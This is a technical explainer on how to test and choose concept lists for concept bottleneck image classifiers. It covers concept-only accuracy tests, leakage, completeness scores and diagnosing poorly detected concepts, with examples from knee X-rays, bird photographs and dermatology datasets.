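# Choosing concepts for concept bottleneck models when expert concepts do not predict the label or cannot be detected in images

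## Concept bottleneck models and two ways an expert concept set fails

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first estimates from an image whether each concept on a fixed list is present ("bone spur", "black wing"), then computes the label from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates, see which concepts produced a prediction and correct the wrong ones. A black-box model, which goes straight from pixels to label, doesn't allow this. Computer vision researchers were building such classifiers by 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its present name and showed that a modern network could keep the concept layer with little loss of accuracy. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than a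 hundred papers on CBMs.

A concept bottleneck model depends on its list of concepts, which domain specialists choose before training in the original setting. This expert concept set can fail if the concepts carry too little information about the label or if the model cannot find them in the images.

### The two parts and how to train them

Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)). The concept detector g takes an image x and returns a score for each of k concepts. The label predictor f takes those k scores and returns the label. In most CBMs f is linear, so the score for a class is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a reader can see how much each concept added. The detector does not have to be linear, and it is usually built on a backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an image into numerical features.

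Their knee task uses 36,369 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, from ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Their bird task uses the 11,788 photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), and the model predicts which of 200 species a bird belongs to from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

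Koh and colleagues took both concept lists from existing datasets, and the word "expert" fits the knee concepts better than the bird concepts. Radiologists working for the Initiative had recorded 18 features besides the grade, and radiologists use features of this kind to assign the grade. Two radiologists read each X-ray for the grade and for joint space narrowing, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, and a single radiologist read everything else. Koh and colleagues kept ten of the 18 features. The bird photographs came with 312 attributes from an online identification guide, and one crowdworker, not a birder, judged each attribute in each picture. The judgements were noisy, since colours such as red and rufous are easy to confuse, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote per species: if more than half of the crows were recorded as having black wings, every crow was given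 black wings. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. The vote affects how results on CUB should be read, because it gives all birds of a species the same concept values. The true concepts therefore identify the species almost by construction, which is the case in few medical datasets.

There are three ways to train the concept detector and the label predictor f. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and receives the detector's imperfect scores only at test time. In sequential training, the detector learns first, and f then learns from the frozen detector's outputs. Joint training fits both at once by minimising (label loss) + λ × (concept loss), where λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. Training approaches the sequential case as λ grows, while the model becomes a black box as λ shrinks to zero because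 the concept labels stop affecting training.

| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Knee grade, root mean square error (grades 0–3) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Scores of a frozen detector | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores of a detector still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black-box model | No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

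The bottleneck does not hurt label prediction on the knee data, but it lowers accuracy on the bird data by between six and seven points. Joint training recovers most of that loss. The recovery is somewhat suspect, because joint training lets the model change what its concept scores encode whenever that helps predict the label.

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and f then recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact sets that concept to "absent", and the grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues simulated this using recorded concept labels instead of a live radiologist. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its label predictor had been trained on true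 concept values. The error of a joint model with a very small λ rose slightly when it was given the correct values, because its concept scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

### What a concept set has to satisfy

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the usual concepts as attributes that are easy to detect in the input and predictive of the target. A concept set can have either property without the other.

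Predictive power depends on the true concept values, regardless of how well a detector recovers them. A concept set C is sufficient for the label Y when I(Y; X | C) = 0, where X is the image and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone who already knew every concept value would learn nothing more about the label from the image. When this quantity is well above zero, the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack, and a better detector cannot supply it. In the knee data, the Initiative's radiologists assessed most of the features only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point, and the dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else. Most knees of grade 0 and grade 1 therefore have the same concept values. Even a perfect detector could not have told them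 apart, and Koh and colleagues merged the two grades into one. The problem came from how the data were recorded rather than from the radiology, but it limits a model in the same way.

Detectability concerns the step from image to concept. Some of the knee features had fractional grades, such as 1.4 for joint space narrowing, to record how the joint had changed between visits. This change may well matter to a clinician, but a single X-ray does not show it, so Koh and colleagues cut the fractions off. They also dropped eight features, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. A radiologist can see a cyst, but the detector had too few examples to learn from, and including these features made the predicted grade worse. A concept can therefore be undetectable because the image does not contain it or because the available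 labels, images and backbone are inadequate, and only the second problem can be fixed.

| | Detectable in the images | Not detectable in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive of the label | Keep the expert set; check that the accuracy really comes from it | Get more concept labels, better images or a stronger backbone; failing that, substitute a visible sign or have a person enter the value |
| Not predictive of the label | Keep the useful concepts and add others that supply the missing information | Look for a new set, in the data as well as with the experts |

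Real concept lists rarely fit a single category. Detectability can be judged one concept at a time, but predictive power depends on the whole set, because a concept that is nearly useless alone can help when combined with others. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) measured this on the knee data. A label predictor had an error between 0.59 and 0.80 when given the true value of a single feature, and 0.16 when given all ten.

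In the same experiment, the knee model's error rose from 0.16 to 0.44 when the label predictor received detected concepts instead of true ones. The listed concepts predict the label well, but the model detects them poorly. The higher error is still not a reason to change the list, because the black-box model of Koh and colleagues, which could use anything in the image, did no better.

Margeloiu and colleagues nonetheless doubted expert lists in general. They thought it often unrealistic to expect concepts to fully capture the relation between input and label, and they pointed out that a narrow bottleneck discards whatever the experts left out. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced the poor accuracy of strict CBMs to an insufficient concept set and an inflexible detector, which scores each concept separately and so cannot represent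 that fur and scales exclude each other. The second problem lies more in the detector's design than in what the images show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues describe both failures, writing that concepts fixed in advance "may not have sufficient predictive power for the task or even be learnable". They say this is why CBMs trail black-box models, and it motivates their own method, which takes its concepts from inside a trained black-box model. They are describing the field as a whole and do not specify which failure affects any given list.

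A bird experiment in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) shows how much an incomplete concept list can reduce accuracy. With only 22 attributes, an independently trained CBM identified the right species 47.6% of the time. Poor detection was not the main cause, since the detector's average AUC was 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every image with the concept scores above every image without it. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such incompleteness normal outside benchmarks, because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows beforehand which concepts a task will need.

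### Leakage

Leakage often keeps either failure from showing up as poor accuracy. Leakage is information about the label that reaches the label predictor through the concept scores but isn't part of what the concepts mean. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so these two concepts cannot separate them. But a detector can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and "tail" slightly above "fur" for dogs, and a label predictor that receives the raw scores can use the difference to identify the species. Formally, concept i leaks when its score Ĉᵢ is more informative about the label Y than its true value Cᵢ is, that is, when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage as this excess divided by the total uncertainty in the label. Hard concepts, which pass on only a yes or a no, can leak much less than soft ones, which pass on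 a probability.

Leakage can make a worthless list of concepts look useful. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a CBM to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on a dataset with every four and five removed. Both concepts were false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 69%, even though training was sequential and the detector was trained without the parity labels. The detector's probabilities reflect how far an image lies from each concept's boundary, and those distances contain enough information about the digit's shape to help predict parity. In a second, synthetic task, the label depended on three concepts, but the model had only two of them. With joint training, it reached an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the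 true values of those two concepts.

It can also compensate for undetectable concepts. If the score for "cyst" does not track cysts, it may still track severity, so the model predicts the label correctly from a misnamed score. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yan and colleagues in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. On the knee data, Margeloiu and colleagues found that joint models with a single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, well below the lowest error achievable from that concept's true value.

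Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that it is necessary wherever the concept set is incomplete. In the 22-attribute bird task, a model with 500 extra unnamed units beside the concepts reached 73.3%. Such units form a residual channel, a path from image to label that bypasses the named concepts. When training included a term that penalises wrong labels after all concepts have been corrected, the model still responded properly to interventions, and its label predictor relied on nearly the same concepts as the one without the channel. This is a fair case for using such a model, but it does not show that the concept list is adequate. The 47.6% is a much better measure of the list's own contribution than the 73.3%.

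### Concept scores from vision-language models

The original CBMs needed a concept label for every training image. Much of the later work avoids this labeling by using a vision-language model (VLM), a model that relates images and text. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that each picture and its caption have nearby vectors in a shared space. To score a concept, one encodes the image as a vector u and a phrase such as "a hooked beak" as a vector v. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). A list of k phrases gives k scores per image, which can serve as a concept detector without training on concept labels. Newer VLMs also answer questions in text, so one can ask whether a concept is present and record the yes or no.

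A phrase can get a high CLIP score because it is associated with an image, even if what it describes isn't visible there. De Santis and colleagues note that concept lists made with language models sometimes include non-visual properties such as "spicy" or "loud", and a photograph of a curry may well score high on "spicy". The scores are also continuous, which makes leakage possible. CLIP was trained on general web images, and Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) write in *AnyBottle* that models of this kind rarely cover the fine-grained concepts of a specialised domain. Knab and colleagues suggest that the field may simply have replaced one demanding assumption, that concept labels are available, with another, that a pretrained model covers the domain.

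### The order of the work

Experts name concepts first and leave detection for later. Knab and colleagues call this the top-down route. They contrast it with a bottom-up route, which finds recurring patterns in a network's features and then names them. Stammer and colleagues use a bottom-up method that starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns, selects the few that the task needs, and names only those. Someone who already has an expert list can use both routes in five steps: test, propose, select, label, and decide.

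Testing the expert list comes first because the remedy depends on how the list fails, and a leaking model can make a bad list look adequate. If the list falls short, the next step is to propose more concepts than the final model will use, either in words or from the features of a trained network. Selection then reduces these candidates to a number that people can inspect. It has to use quick provisional scores, such as CLIP scores, because labelling every candidate carefully would take too much work. Only the selected concepts are then labelled carefully. Finally, the builder and the experts decide which concepts to keep, what to call them, and what to do about a concept that the experts insist on but the images do not show.

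## Testing whether the expert concepts can predict the label

A builder can test how well the expert concepts predict the label without using any images, by training a label predictor directly on the recorded concept labels and measuring its accuracy on unseen cases. The test uses no concept detector, so this concept-only accuracy is not lowered by detection errors or raised by leakage through a detector's scores. If concept-only accuracy is well below a black-box model's accuracy, the concept list probably lacks something that the images show.

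### Running the test

The data form a table with one row per image, one column per concept and a column for the label. The builder splits the rows into training, validation and test sets, keeping all images of one patient in the same set. Three kinds of label predictor are enough: logistic regression (a linear model), a small neural network, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The builder compares their accuracy with that of a black-box model trained and tested on the same images. The builder also compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, because a useless list of concepts can score well when one label dominates.

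Suppose a dataset has 500 malignant and 500 benign images, and one concept, an irregular border, is present in 350 of the malignant images and 150 of the benign ones. Of the 500 images with the concept, 350 are malignant, and of the 500 without it, 350 are benign. The best rule based on this concept is therefore to predict "malignant" when it is present and "benign" when it is absent, which gets 700 of the 1,000 images right. Accuracy is 70% with a perfect concept detector and falls to 62% if the detector errs at random in a fifth of the images. If a black-box model reaches 90%, improving the detector cannot close the 20-point gap, because the concept set lacks the necessary information. If a CBM scored 85% with this concept alone, the extra 15 points would come from leakage.

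The comparison can also show that the listed concepts predict the label well enough, as it did for the knee X-rays, where the true concept values predicted the grade much better than the black-box model did.

An independently trained CBM gives the same number when every concept is corrected at test time, because its label predictor learned from true concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this result as a baseline on the 22-attribute version of CUB. His model with 500 unnamed units exceeded it after only some of the concepts had been corrected, which suggests that the model was using information from outside the concept list.

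### Missing concepts or too simple a label predictor

Concept-only accuracy can be low even when the concepts determine the label. For example, a lesion might be malignant when exactly one of two signs is present. If all four combinations of the signs are equally common, a linear predictor can be at most 75% accurate, while a small neural network or a set of trees can classify all four correctly. When the flexible predictors clearly beat the linear one, the concepts contain the information, and the remedy is a nonlinear label predictor or a new concept that names the combination. When all three predictors level off at about the same accuracy, well below the black-box model, the concept list is more likely to be the problem. Repeating the test with half the training rows helps check this, because accuracy that is still rising with more rows suggests a shortage of data.

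*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends the two-sign example to m independent concepts, each present half the time, with a label that depends on whether the number of present concepts is odd. All m concepts together determine the label, but any m − 1 of them predict it no better than chance. This is the extreme case of concepts that help only in combination, and few diagnoses work this way.

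Another check doesn't require training a predictor. A label predictor that uses only concept values gives the same answer for any two images with the same values, so its accuracy is highest when it chooses the most common label for each combination of values. *DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) computed this maximum accuracy for *SkinCon* (2023), a dataset of 3,230 clinical photographs that experts labeled with 48 skin concepts, such as plaque, scale and ulcer. The photographs had only 813 distinct combinations of concept values, and 11.1% of the photographs had the same description, "plaque and erythema" (a raised red patch). The maximum accuracy was 38.9% for naming one of 113 diseases. For nine broad categories it was 77.6%, compared with 65.1% for always answering "inflammatory".

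These ceilings overstate the achievable accuracy, because a row that occurs only once always counts as correct. The best model that Huang and colleagues tried predicted the correct disease for 19.0% of held-out images. For the nine categories, logistic regression reached 67.7% accuracy, boosted trees 68.0% and a neural network 68.8%, while always guessing the most common category gave 64.9%. The three predictors work very differently but scored within about a percentage point of each other, which suggests that the concept list limits overall accuracy, rather than the choice of predictor.

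The concepts contained usable information about rare diseases that the standard predictors missed, and plain accuracy hid this. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers over the categories so that each counts equally, was 0.257 for the best standard predictor. A graph neural network raised it to 0.411, and the same network without its graph still reached 0.392. Most of the gain came from how Huang and colleagues trained the network, with extra weight on rare categories and the individual diseases as a second target. Overall accuracy fell to about 52%. A builder who cares most about uncommon cancers should choose a metric and training weights that suit that goal before concluding that the experts' concepts are inadequate.

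Sometimes the concepts cannot separate two labels because the labels themselves overlap. Huang and colleagues summarised each disease by its typical concepts, and 29 of the 113 diseases had exactly the same summary as at least one other. One such group contained malignant melanoma and superficial spreading melanoma, which is a subtype of melanoma. Merging these two labels makes more sense than searching for a concept to separate them.

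Huang and colleagues did not train an image model for comparison, but Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) did in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*. They used 20,411 records from four skin datasets, with the same 48 concepts and nine categories. The AUC, averaged over the categories, was 0.856 for boosted trees on the concepts, 0.838 for logistic regression on the concepts, and 0.891 for boosted trees on image features. By this measure, the dermatologists' concepts predict the category nearly as well as the image features do. The image features came from DINOv3, a general-purpose network that was not adapted to skin disease, so a black-box model built for skin disease would probably widen the gap.

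The source of the concept labels may also make the concepts look more predictive than they are. For more than half the records, a language model extracted the concepts from experts' captions, and for 7,500 of those records it took the diagnosis from the same text. Someone who writes a caption knowing the diagnosis is likely to mention the signs that fit it and leave out the rest. The concept labels then contain a little information from the diagnosis itself, which inflates the test result. Annotators who do not know the diagnosis produce the labels least affected by this bias.

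Expert labels need checking too. In *SkinCon*, independent validators agreed with the published labels 94% of the time. But a photograph has on average only about three of the 48 concepts, so if the 94% includes agreement that a concept is absent, a validator who marked every concept absent would have agreed about as often. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) reports that the labels, including those for erythema, depend on skin tone. It also removed near-duplicates, which left only 2,217 of the 3,230 photographs. When copies of a photograph are in both the training and test sets, test results look better than they are.

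### Why the concept labels have to come from individual images

A perfect score with the usual concept labels in CUB, the standard benchmark for CBMs, is not evidence that the attributes describe the birds adequately. These labels are the same for every image of a species, and each species has its own combination of the 112 values. A label predictor can therefore be right every time by memorising which combination belongs to which species. Almost any list of attributes would allow this. Eight yes-or-no attributes give 256 combinations, enough for 200 species, and random codes unrelated to birds would work just as well.

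Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species labels, which are set by majority vote, with the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Discarding every label the crowdworkers were not certain about removed almost half the pairs and raised agreement only to about 84%, so careless guessing is not the main explanation. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw an attribute that the species label marked as absent. Majority voting produces such cases when, for example, males and females of a species look different. In the rest, the species label included an attribute that the crowdworker had not recorded, often because the bird's pose or a branch hid it.

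A detector that reported exactly what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on those labels scored 94.8%. It could only have scored that high by predicting what is typical of the species, including attributes not visible in the photograph.

With the per-image labels, however, the best label predictor in the concept-only test, a neural network with two hidden layers, identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the attributes are useful, but published CBMs exceed 70% on the same task. Much of the difference comes from image features outside the body part that a concept names.

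| Concept labels and measure | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees | Image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, per image, 200 species, accuracy | 32.5% | 37.5% | 36.0% | 82.5% |
| SkinCon, nine categories, accuracy | 67.7% | 68.8% | 68.0% | not measured |
| Four skin datasets, nine categories, AUC | 0.838 | not reported | 0.856 | 0.891 |

The CUB row uses labels in which Saralajew and colleagues blanked the attributes that crowdworkers had marked as not observable. The last figure in the row is for the black-box image model of Koh and colleagues. The neural network's five-point gain over logistic regression is worth having, but the network is still 45 points below the image model, a gap that a better label predictor will not close.

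A CBM that relies only on its concepts could score above 37.5%. Some crowdworkers recorded tail colours when only the head was visible, so cleaner labels might well support higher accuracy. The labels are also binary, whereas a detector can legitimately indicate that a beak is slightly or strongly curved. The training set was small, with 4,796 images, or about 24 for each of the 200 species. Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band". A CBM that scores 45% on CUB may well be relying on its concepts, but a score of 75% would need another explanation.

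### Mutual information and completeness

Accuracy is a coarse measure because a concept can make a diagnosis much more likely without changing the best guess. Mutual information takes such changes in probability into account. For concepts C and label Y, it is I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known. In the example with 500 malignant and 500 benign images, H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the concept leaves 0.88 bits, so I(C; Y) is 0.12 bits. The predictions of a black-box model that classifies 90% of each class correctly provide 0.53 bits. The concept's accuracy is halfway between chance and the black-box model's, but the concept provides less than a quarter as much information about the label.

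If the image settles the concept values, the information it holds about the label splits into two parts:

I(X; Y) = I(C; Y) + I(X; Y | C)

The last term is the information that the concepts miss, and it is zero for a sufficient set. Counting images works for one concept but not for 48, which allow about 280 trillion combinations. A practical substitute is the test-set log loss of a label predictor that uses only the concepts, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. Apart from sampling error, this loss is never smaller than H(Y | C), so H(Y) minus the loss is a conservative estimate of I(C; Y). Subtracting the black-box model's log loss from the label predictor's gives a rough estimate of the missing information.

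The same idea applies to adding a single concept. *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes judging a new concept by how much it changes the predicted label distribution once the existing concepts are known. Averaged over images, this change is the mutual information between the new concept and the label, given the existing concepts. A concept that duplicates existing ones scores zero, even if it predicts the label well on its own.

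Yeh and colleagues put the concept-only comparison on a scale from 0 to 1 and call it the completeness score:

η = (A_concepts − a) / (A_model − a)

Here A_model is the accuracy of the full model, A_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The score is meant to explain an existing network. A small added network maps the concept scores back into the existing network's internal features, and the frozen remainder of that network then predicts the label. Because the concept scores come from the network's own features, they can leak information about the label beyond the concepts themselves. For testing an expert list, it is safer to set A_concepts to the accuracy obtained from true concept labels and A_model to the black-box accuracy.

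The single-concept example then has a completeness of (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a closed formula for one binary concept and a binary label, which also yields 0.70 for A_concepts, so this example requires no training. The per-image CUB attributes have a completeness of about 0.45 with the black-box model of Koh and colleagues as the reference. When classes are unbalanced, the share of the most common label is a fairer value for a than the accuracy of random guessing. On the nine skin categories, the best concept-only accuracy in the table is 58 points above random guessing but only four points above always answering "inflammatory".

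Pairs of images with nearly the same concept values but different labels often identify the missing concept, which a low completeness score does not. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) gives an example with rotated handwritten digits. Of 25,000 test images, 2,120 were classified correctly from the model's full internal features but not from its concept scores alone. The most common error, in 108 images, was classifying a four as a seven. Each of these fours was paired with the seven whose concept scores were closest. Using the full features, both digits were classified correctly in 85% of pairs, but using the concept scores, both were classified as sevens in 88%. The concept labels were based on the assumption that a seven has a diagonal stroke, but many people write that stroke almost upright, which makes the seven resemble a four with an open top. Model builders can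 find such pairs in their own images and ask experts what distinguishes the two images in each pair.

### How large the set should be

Adding concepts can only increase the information in the list, but a longer list also gives the label predictor more weights to estimate from the same data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar try to capture this trade-off in their Theorem 1. It treats each image as a vector of d features, such as a CLIP embedding, and each concept as a direction in that space. With n training images and |C| concepts, the theorem gives the expected squared error of the concept model as

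R_C = [1 − n(d − |C|) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · R_b + n[1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] · ε

R_b is the error of a linear model that uses all d features. The misspecification term ε measures how much of the true labelling rule lies outside the directions that the concepts cover, and it is zero when they cover all of it. When ε is zero, the concept model has a lower error than the full-feature model according to the formula, and this advantage grows with fewer concepts. A large ε can cancel the advantage. It therefore makes sense to choose the smallest set of concepts that keeps ε close to zero.

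The proof assumes that the label is an exact, noiseless linear function of the features, that the features are isotropic (they vary equally in every direction), and that there are no more training images than features. Real embeddings and diagnoses satisfy none of these assumptions exactly.

The proof is also flawed because one step replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with the product of the pseudoinverses in reverse order, which is not valid in general. For example, with 512 features, 100 training images and 20 concepts that cover the labelling rule completely, fitting 20 weights to 100 noise-free examples recovers the rule exactly. The error should therefore be zero, but the formula gives 81% of the full-feature model's error. The formula is a guide to the direction of the effects, but it should not be used to calculate the size of a concept set.

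Standard least-squares theory still supports the advice. For isotropic Gaussian features and more images (n) than concepts (|C|), the expected error is ε(n − 1) / (n − |C| − 1). With 100 images, the factor multiplying ε is 1.25 for 20 concepts and 5.2 for 80, so the longer list lowers the expected error only if it cuts ε by more than three quarters. With 1,000 images, the factors are 1.02 and 1.09, so a modest reduction in ε is enough to justify the extra concepts.

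Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, using sets of 20 to 50 concepts scored by CLIP. Smaller sets did better with fewer than about 100 training images, and larger sets did better with more than about 200.

Expert lists often contain more concepts than are needed to predict the label. Wermelinger and colleagues removed the 48 skin concepts one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced performance least. They could remove 18 without a significant fall in AUC, but only eight without a significant fall in average precision, which is more sensitive to rare categories. They warn that a removed concept may still be informative, since the remaining ones may make up for its absence.

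## Testing whether the concepts can be detected in the images

A concept list that passes the concept-only test can still fail if the model cannot detect its concepts. To check this, the builder trains a detector for each concept and compares its scores with the concept labels on held-out images. If they match poorly, the builder next has to find out why.

### Why detectors miss concepts

Some concepts are not visual. For example, "warm to the touch" helps a doctor recognise an inflamed joint, but an ordinary photograph does not record temperature. A detector for warmth might pick up redness instead, since the two often occur together, but then the concept should be called "redness".

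Other concepts are hidden or out of frame in some images, including many CUB photographs. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used CUB photographs of two sparrow species in a study with human participants, and excluded every picture that did not clearly show all the relevant body parts.

Low image resolution can also make a concept undetectable. In *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), detectors did no better than chance at identifying whether cartoon robots drawn at 32 by 32 pixels had knees.

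Rare concepts give a detector too few examples to learn from. A sign that occurs in 2% of 1,000 training images, for instance, provides only 20. Koh and colleagues dropped cysts from the knee data because they were too rare.

Inconsistent labels have a similar effect. If one dermatologist records erythema for any redness and another only for marked redness, the detector has no single target to learn. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets used most in CBM papers since 2020 and found subjective concepts in eight and noisy annotations in at least six.

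The backbone's features may also lack the concept. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) took a CLIP model trained on web images and tested it on breast ultrasound and mammography. Its performance dropped for echogenicity (how bright tissue looks on ultrasound), for the shadow or bright area behind a lesion, and for calcifications in mammograms. They suspect that web images contain too few examples of effects that depend on scanner physics.

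### Scoring each concept

The simplest detector is a logistic regression on the backbone's frozen features, and the usual score is its AUC on held-out images. Accuracy is a poor substitute when a concept is rare, because a detector that always predicts the concept is absent would still be right on most images.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) shows how far the two measures can differ. The study used 40,083 chest X-rays, 80% of them for training, and 11 concepts that a radiologist had refined from an earlier list.

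| Chest X-ray concept | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pleural disease | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Nodular disease | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Opacities | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mass | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pneumonitis | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Infection | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Absent lung markings | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Irregular hilum or mediastinum | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Consolidation | 0.72 | 0.85 |
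| Average | 0.80 | 0.81 |

An irregular hilum or mediastinum (the central region of the chest) has the highest accuracy of any concept but nearly the lowest AUC. Rafferty and colleagues note that rarer concepts tend to score lower, but rarity is unlikely to be the only cause. A program extracted the labels from written reports by searching for phrases on a radiologist's list, so if the radiologist who wrote a report saw a finding but did not mention it, the finding probably counts as absent. The network received the X-rays at 299 by 299 pixels, which may be too coarse to show small nodules. Radiologists infer "infection" from several findings rather than seeing it directly. We cannot tell from the AUCs alone which of these explanations is right.

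Concept scores detected at this level were still useful for predicting disease. The best model that used them had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for a black-box network of the same design trained directly on the diseases. The extra guidance from concept labels may explain part of this gap, but its size suggests that the black-box network was poorly trained.

Average precision (AP) is a common alternative to AUC for rare concepts. Precision is the share of flagged images that have the concept, and AP averages precision as the detection threshold is lowered until the detector has found every true case. An uninformative detector has an AP about equal to the concept's frequency, so an AP of 30% is far better than chance for a concept present in 2% of images but no better than chance for one present in 30%.

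Both measures need enough positive cases in the test set. With 10 positives among 200 test images, a measured AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17. With 100 positives among 2,000 images, the margin is about 0.05.

A detector can score well by relying on something that usually appears alongside the concept, rather than on the concept itself. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, trained detectors for parts of everyday objects, such as a lampshade, with and without outlines showing where each part was. Mean AP was about 88% in both cases, but the image region that contributed most to the score was on or near the right part 84% of the time with outlines and only 40% without.

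### Finding the cause of a low score

When a concept is detected poorly, the effect of changing the images, the labels or the network depends on the cause, so the builder should make one change at a time.

| Possible cause | What to try | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Not visual | Ask experts to judge the concept from the image alone | They do no better than guessing |
| Hidden or out of frame | Let annotators answer "cannot tell" | AUC is higher on the images where they could tell |
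| Lost at this resolution | Retrain on larger images, or crop to the relevant area | AUC rises |
| Too rare | Train on a quarter, a half and all of the images | AUC is still rising at the end |
| Inconsistent labels | Have two experts label the same images independently | They often disagree |
| Absent from the backbone's features | Try a second backbone, or retrain part of the first | AUC rises with the same images and labels |

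The human annotators are a sensible place to start, since their answers help with several of the rows. Two annotators who each mark 5% of the images at random will agree on 90.5% of them, so the builder should correct raw agreement for chance using Cohen's kappa: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Agreement of 94% on a concept this rare gives a kappa of only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

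Label errors also limit the AUC a detector can reach. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images and a random tenth of the labels are wrong. Then only half of the images labelled "present" show the concept, and a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.74. If the concept were present in half the images, the measured AUC would be 0.90 at the same error rate. A builder who finds an AUC of 0.74 for a rare concept should have experts relabel part of the test set before giving up on the detector.

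More specialised pretraining does not always produce a better backbone. Harmanani and colleagues also tested BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million images and captions from scientific sources. It detected the breast concepts less well overall than the web-trained CLIP model, even though CLIP was weak on scanner-specific signs. The best results came from a CLIP model that they had trained further on the breast images, with concept labels, diagnoses and written descriptions.

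Even a small amount of retraining can change whether a concept appears detectable. Yan and colleagues compared a fully frozen CLIP encoder with one whose final block they trained along with the detectors. Training the final block raised mean AP from 63% to 99% on FunnyBirds (a dataset of computer-generated birds), from 60% to 82% on architectural features of monuments, and from 83% to 89% on parts of everyday objects. A low score on frozen features therefore shows only that a simple detector cannot find the concept in those features.

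Raw CLIP scores are even weaker evidence. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that they were poor indicators of whether an object was present. When the score was split into components, the component tied to the object detected it much better than the whole score did, while the component tied to the context did poorly. A concept with a poor CLIP score may still be detectable, so it is worth training a detector for it before discarding it.

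### Concepts that are harder to learn than the label

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested the common assumption that a concept such as "bed" is easier for a network to learn than a class such as "bedroom". They trained a logistic regression for each concept on features from ResNet18, a small network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. For the classes, they used the scores of the classifiers that the concepts were meant to explain.

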